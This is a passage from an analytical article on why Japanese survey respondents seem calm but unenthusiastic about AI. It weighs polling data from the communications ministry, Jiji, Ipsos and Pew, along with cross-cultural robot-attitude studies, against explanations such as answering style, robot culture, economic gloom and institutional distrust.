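The two polls differ by 28 points overall but hardly at all for people in their 30s and 40s. Much of the difference comes from whom they count. The ministry's 58.8% is the plain average of its six age groups, so it gives teenagers as much weight as people in their 40s, who are far more numerous, and leaves out people over 69. The plain average of the five Jiji groups in the table is 41%. Jiji's overall figure is 10 points lower, largely because it includes people in their 70s and older, who evidently use AI very little. That 10-point gap and the ministry's inclusion of teenagers together account for about 17 of the 28 points.

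Wording probably explains most of the remaining gap. The ministry counts everyone who has ever tried generative AI, and about 15% of them either used it less than once a month or hadn't used it in the past year. Excluding them would lower the ministry's figure for adults from 52% to about 45%. Jiji's use of interviewers may explain the last few points, although its age groups are small enough for chance to matter as well.

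Few Japanese people who don't use AI say it's because they distrust it, so low use isn't good evidence of scepticism. Among those who had not used text-generating AI, 10% told the ministry they were worried about leaks, security or safety, and 7% about quality. Both figures were about twice as high among American non-users. More common answers in Japan were that AI wasn't necessary for their life or work (42%) and that they didn't know how to use it (39%, the highest of the four countries). Concern about accuracy was more common among Tokyo's non-users, at 22%, but 35% of them had no particular reason for not using AI.

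The ministry also asked people what generative AI is to them, and the Japanese answers don't fit the robot-friendly stereotype. Only 11% of Japanese respondents described it as a friend, compared with 14% in Germany, 25% in the United States and 40% in China. The most common answer in Japan was "a machine or tool", at 38%. The ministry suggests that people may feel closer to AI as they use it more, so the Japanese figure could rise. Jiji found that 25% of adults believe more advanced AI will replace their friends and family, while 65% do not.

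## Does robot culture explain the answers?

Japanese respondents are also less likely to agree with statements that express neither hope nor fear. In 2026 Ipsos found that Japan had the lowest agreement of all 32 countries on two such statements. Only 48% said they had a good understanding of what AI is, and 68% said companies should have to disclose their use of AI, compared with an average of 80%. If Japanese respondents are just reluctant to agree with survey statements, their low nervousness needs no cultural explanation.

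### Is low nervousness an answering style?

The 2026 shortfalls vary widely from statement to statement, whereas a uniform habit would produce similar shortfalls on all of them. The last row below comes from PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026), a summary of the Ipsos results for Japan.

| Statement | Japan | Average | Shortfall (points) |
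|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and services make me nervous | 31% | 50% | 19 |
| Companies using AI will protect my data | 30% | 47% | 17 |
| Companies should disclose their use of AI | 68% | 80% | 12 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 50% | 55% | 5 |
| AI products and services make me excited | 47% | 51% | 4 |
| AI will greatly change my daily life in 3–5 years | 64% | 66% | 2 |

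Answering style could still explain part of this. If habit explains the whole disclosure gap, correcting for it adds 12 points to every Japanese figure, which raises nervousness to 43%, trust in companies to 42% and excitement to 59%. A 2-point correction puts nervousness at 33% and excitement at 49%. Across that range, the Japanese remain less nervous than average and less trusting of companies. Their excitement is below average with the 2-point correction and above average with the 12-point one.

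The statement about understanding AI does not clearly justify a larger correction. The average for that statement was 67% in 2024 (Ipsos, 2024), 19 points above Japan's 2026 figure. But claiming a good understanding is a small boast, which some people may be too modest to make, and others may really not understand AI well. Adding 19 points would bring Japanese nervousness exactly up to average, but it would also put excitement at 66%, making Japan one of the keener countries.

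Net excitement is the share of people who agree that AI excites them minus the share who agree that it makes them nervous. If reluctance to agree lowers both shares by the same number of points, the difference stays the same, so there is no need to guess the size of the correction. Japan's result is 47 − 31 = +16, compared with +1 on average, +34 in South Korea and −31 in the United States, so Japan still leans positive. If reluctance instead removes a fixed fraction of the people who would have agreed, the ratio of the two shares is the better measure. It gives the same order, with 1.9 in South Korea, 1.5 in Japan, 1.0 on average and 0.5 in the United States.

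Subtracting nervousness from excitement hides how much of each people feel, though. India also scores +16, with 79% excited and 63% nervous, as does Thailand, with 77% and 61%. Either Indians and Japanese have similar opinions but very different answering styles, or Indians feel much more of both emotions. The +16 score is consistent with both explanations.

It also fails if reluctance affects the two statements differently. Some people might be embarrassed to admit to nerves but not to excitement, for example. Translation could also affect the two statements differently. The Japanese versions of the Ipsos results use *wakuwaku* for excitement and *fuan* for nervousness. *Wakuwaku* suggests a thrill of anticipation, which is a strong feeling to have about software, while *fuan* is an everyday word for unease. If *wakuwaku* is harder to agree with than "excited" and *fuan* easier than "nervous",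 +16 understates how favourable the Japanese are. That is a guess, and only an experiment with alternative translations could test it.

That 55% disagreed with the statement about nervousness is better evidence that the calm is real. A habit of disagreeing could produce that figure, but the habit should then show up in other answers. When Ipsos asked whether AI's benefits for society outweigh its burden on the environment, 46% of Japanese respondents agreed and only 31% disagreed, according to PR Times, so they evidently weren't disagreeing out of habit. Japanese concern was also slightly below the median in Pew's 2025 question, which didn't ask people to agree or disagree with a statement.

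### Is Japan different from its neighbours?

Polls of Japan's neighbours, which don't share Shinto, give little support to the idea that it makes the Japanese calm about AI. Pew Research Center found less concern in South Korea than in Japan in 2025. In its 2019–2020 survey, four publics were more likely than Japan's to call AI good for society: those of Singapore, South Korea, India and Taiwan. Ipsos found the Japanese less nervous than South Koreans and the Chinese, but the 9-point gap is small enough that answering style could explain it.

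South Koreans are calm about AI without Shinto, so a country can have this attitude without it, and the polls give no reason to think Shinto was necessary in Japan. It could still have an effect there, since different causes can produce the same attitude.

Buddhism could explain attitudes across more of the region, but Thailand is overwhelmingly Buddhist and 61% of people there are nervous about AI. A defender of this explanation could answer that the idea of Buddha-nature in everything belongs to East Asian Buddhism, not Thai Buddhism. Buddhism would still not explain why mostly Hindu India approved of AI about as readily as Japan in 2019–2020.

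Japan clearly differs from other Asian countries in excitement about AI. It is less excited than they are, which is the opposite of what the stereotype predicts. Ipsos found that 47% of respondents in Japan were excited, compared with 83% in China, 76% in Indonesia, 74% in South Korea, 71% in Malaysia and 61% in Singapore. Adding the 12 points for answering style would bring Japan roughly level with Singapore but leave it 15 points behind South Korea.

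### Do the Japanese like robots more?

In Pew's earlier survey, Japan's high approval of robots concerned automated jobs, which people can welcome without being fond of robots. Researchers in human-robot interaction have studied fondness for robots directly, but mostly in small, unrepresentative samples.

For *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (2008), MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho emailed random samples of staff at Indiana University and Osaka University, and 731 people took part. They filled in a questionnaire and took two implicit association tests. In one test, a participant presses one key for a silhouette of a robot or a weapon, and another key for a person or a harmless object. The pairings then switch, so that robots share a key with harmless objects. Someone who is faster with the first arrangement associates weapons more strongly with robots than with people. The other test used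 pleasant and unpleasant words in place of the objects.

Because 95% of the Osaka participants were men, the fairest comparison is between men. Both groups said they preferred people to robots, the Japanese by 1.76 points and the Americans by 2.23 on a scale that ran to 3. The Japanese felt about half a point warmer towards robots than the Americans did on an 11-point scale. On the test with pleasant words, both groups associated pleasantness more with people than with robots, and their average scores were the same. Both also associated weapons more with robots, though the Japanese did so less strongly.

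The Japanese staff had much more experience of robots, from reading about them to building them. But across the whole sample, people who said they were not at all familiar with robots felt warmer towards them than people who were familiar with them. MacDorman and colleagues suggest that the first group were picturing the robots of popular culture, while others were thinking of the laboratory machines they program. If so, living among real robots may do little to make people fonder of them.

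University staff aren't typical of either country, and an implicit test can pick up associations that people have absorbed from the news but don't agree with. MacDorman and colleagues point out that the Japanese see themselves as a robot-friendly people, and that questionnaire respondents who aren't sure what they think may give answers that fit that image. The stereotype could therefore raise the ratings that people cite as evidence for it.

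Fourteen years later, *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) found a similar split between stated and implicit attitudes. Of the 669 Japanese and Dutch people recruited online for its two experiments, only 320 completed both the questionnaire and the reaction-time tests. More than half of the Japanese recruits dropped out or had incomplete data, so those who remained may be unusual.

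The 14-item questionnaire measured negative attitudes to robots on a scale from 14 to 70. In the first experiment, with younger adults, the Japanese averaged 38 and the Dutch 44, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In the second, with mostly older participants, both averaged 36. The Japanese were more positive than the Dutch about robots with emotions in the first experiment and about interacting with robots in the second, so the difference in stated attitudes was not consistent. Neither experiment found a significant difference in implicit attitudes, and both nationalities mildly favoured humans over robots.

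The strongest evidence for something distinctively Japanese concerns robots that look or act human. In *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, Castelo and Sarvary (2022) ran three online studies with about 400 people each. They showed participants pictures and asked how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel, then reversed the scores to measure comfort from 0 to 10. In the first study, Americans were more comfortable than the Japanese with two simple household robots, and the two groups did not differ significantly on Nadine, a robot with realistic skin and hair. That study is hard to interpret because the Japanese participants answered in English, but the second study used Japanese.

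| Picture shown | Americans | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| A woman, labelled as human | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| Kuri, a simple household robot | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| The same woman, labelled as a robot | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Nadine, a robot built to look like her | 3.3 | 5.2 |

The Japanese ratings are closer together, which could come from a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. That habit is a harder explanation to apply to the third study, in which Castelo and Sarvary told some participants that the robot Pepper could understand and express emotions and told others that it could not. Americans were less comfortable with the emotional version (5.9 against 6.8), while the Japanese were slightly more comfortable with it (5.6 against 5.0), although the Japanese difference was only borderline significant.

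This study also gives some direct support to the animism explanation, which otherwise lacks it. Japanese participants averaged 2.9 on an 11-point scale when asked whether robots have a soul, while Americans averaged 0.7. Japanese participants who attributed more of a mind, soul and consciousness to robots also tended to be a little more comfortable with the emotional Pepper. But 2.9 is still low on the scale, and the Japanese were no more comfortable with that robot than Americans were. They did not share the American aversion to machines that seem human, which is close to what Kaplan predicted.

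For *Who like androids more* (Bartneck, 2008), 112 people connected with universities in Japan and the United States rated pictures of robots, computer-generated faces and real women presented as robots. The Japanese participants liked the toy-like and mechanical robots more than the Americans did and the humanlike ones less, nearly the reverse of the later finding. Liking a face is different from not being unnerved by it, and the two studies used different pictures, but their results are still hard to reconcile.

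In the survey by Syrdal and colleagues, 335 British and Japanese people described in their own words how they felt about humanoid robots becoming widespread. About 71% of the Japanese mentioned something negative, compared with 48% of the British, and the Japanese were nearly three times as likely to mention harm to people's minds or to society, such as laziness or unemployment. The usual objection about answering styles doesn't apply, because nobody had to agree with a prepared statement. However, the British sample may have been unusually friendly to robots, because recruitment began with acquaintances of people who had volunteered for robot experiments.

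These differences are too small and inconsistent to explain the wide gap in nervousness between Japan and the United States. If affection for robots caused the gap, that affection should be easier to detect. Japanese people may well be more relaxed about a chatbot that talks as if it had feelings, but that is a much narrower claim than the robot-friendly stereotype.

None of the experiments measured attitudes to both robots and AI software, so they can't rule out a link between the two within individuals. The closest evidence comes from Diana and colleagues, who also tested reactions to human figures on a screen. People's stated attitudes to robots didn't predict their implicit reactions to the figures in either country. If attitudes don't carry over from a robot to a human figure on a screen, they may not carry over to a program that scores loan applications.

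This evidence fits a practical account of robot culture better than one based on affection for robots. MacDorman and colleagues attribute Japan's use of robots partly to companies that retrained workers for other jobs when they automated, and to a government that saw robots as an answer to an ageing population. That history would explain why so many Japanese people approved of job automation in 2019–2020 without being especially fond of robots. It is less reassuring about AI, which over a third of Japanese workers now expect to replace them.

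### Economic gloom, distrust and low use

Even if robot culture doesn't explain why Japanese people are calm about AI, other factors may explain why their hopes for it are modest. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation proposes three causes for what it calls Japan's pessimism: a bleak economic outlook, distrust of institutions and little experience of using AI. A good explanation would have to identify causes that lower hopes and trust without also making people afraid.

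The economic argument is that people with uncertain prospects pay more attention to a new technology's risks than to its benefits. In surveys, the Japanese are gloomier about their economy than other Asians, and Ipsos (2025) observes that people in the countries most enthusiastic about AI are also much more likely to expect it to improve their economies. That correlation is nearly circular, since expecting AI to help the economy is already a favourable opinion of AI. A fairer test would compare enthusiasm for AI with general economic expectations. If the argument is right, the Japanese should also be more nervous about AI than they are, because people who dwell on risks should be uneasy.

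Economic gloom fits the answers about work better. Ipsos' *「AI にワクワクする」を感じている日本人 51％* (2023) ("51% of Japanese Feel Excited by AI") reports that only 19% in Japan expected AI to improve their own job, the lowest share of 31 countries. Ipsos asked how the job would change, so reluctance to agree with a statement is a less likely explanation. Ipsos' Japanese office thought people sensed AI's potential but couldn't yet picture what it would do for them at work. Either that difficulty or economic gloom would produce the low share.

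Distrust of institutions is a simpler explanation. Large companies and the government are promoting AI in Japan, and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation argues that suspicion of them spreads to the technology, as it did with the national identity card, My Number. This fits the low trust in companies to protect personal data and in Japan to regulate AI. Distrust could also reduce excitement about AI if people doubt that these institutions will share the benefits. But people would normally worry more about a technology if they distrusted those in charge of it, so the low nervousness about AI becomes harder to explain.

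Low use is the easiest explanation to test, because use has changed so much. The foundation relies on figures from 2023 and 2024, including a 2023 survey in which 36% of 18-year-olds had used generative AI. By fiscal 2025, nearly all the teenagers in the communications ministry's survey had used it, and use among the survey's adult respondents had risen more than fivefold in two years.

Enthusiasm barely changed over roughly the same period, though nervousness rose. Excitement went from 51% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, and the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks went from 52% to 50%. Both changes are within the margin of error. If unfamiliarity had been the main reason for low enthusiasm, such a large rise in use should have increased it.

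The comparison is imperfect because the use figures come from the ministry and the attitudes from Ipsos, whose panel members probably took up AI earlier than most people, so use may have grown less among them. Many new users have also only tried a chatbot a few times. Average excitement across countries fell only from 53% in 2024 to 51% in 2026, so growing use had little worldwide loss of enthusiasm to offset. Users may still be keener than non-users, though the Sasakawa Peace Foundation acknowledges that this could be because pessimists are less inclined to try AI.

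The explanation also can't be that the Japanese expect AI to have little effect on them. In Japan, 64% expect it to change their daily lives greatly, which is almost exactly the international average, even though most expect no effect on their health. They may be thinking of fairly mundane changes. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the uses that appeal to them most are better search results, summaries and translation, which could change a working day considerably without being very exciting or frightening.
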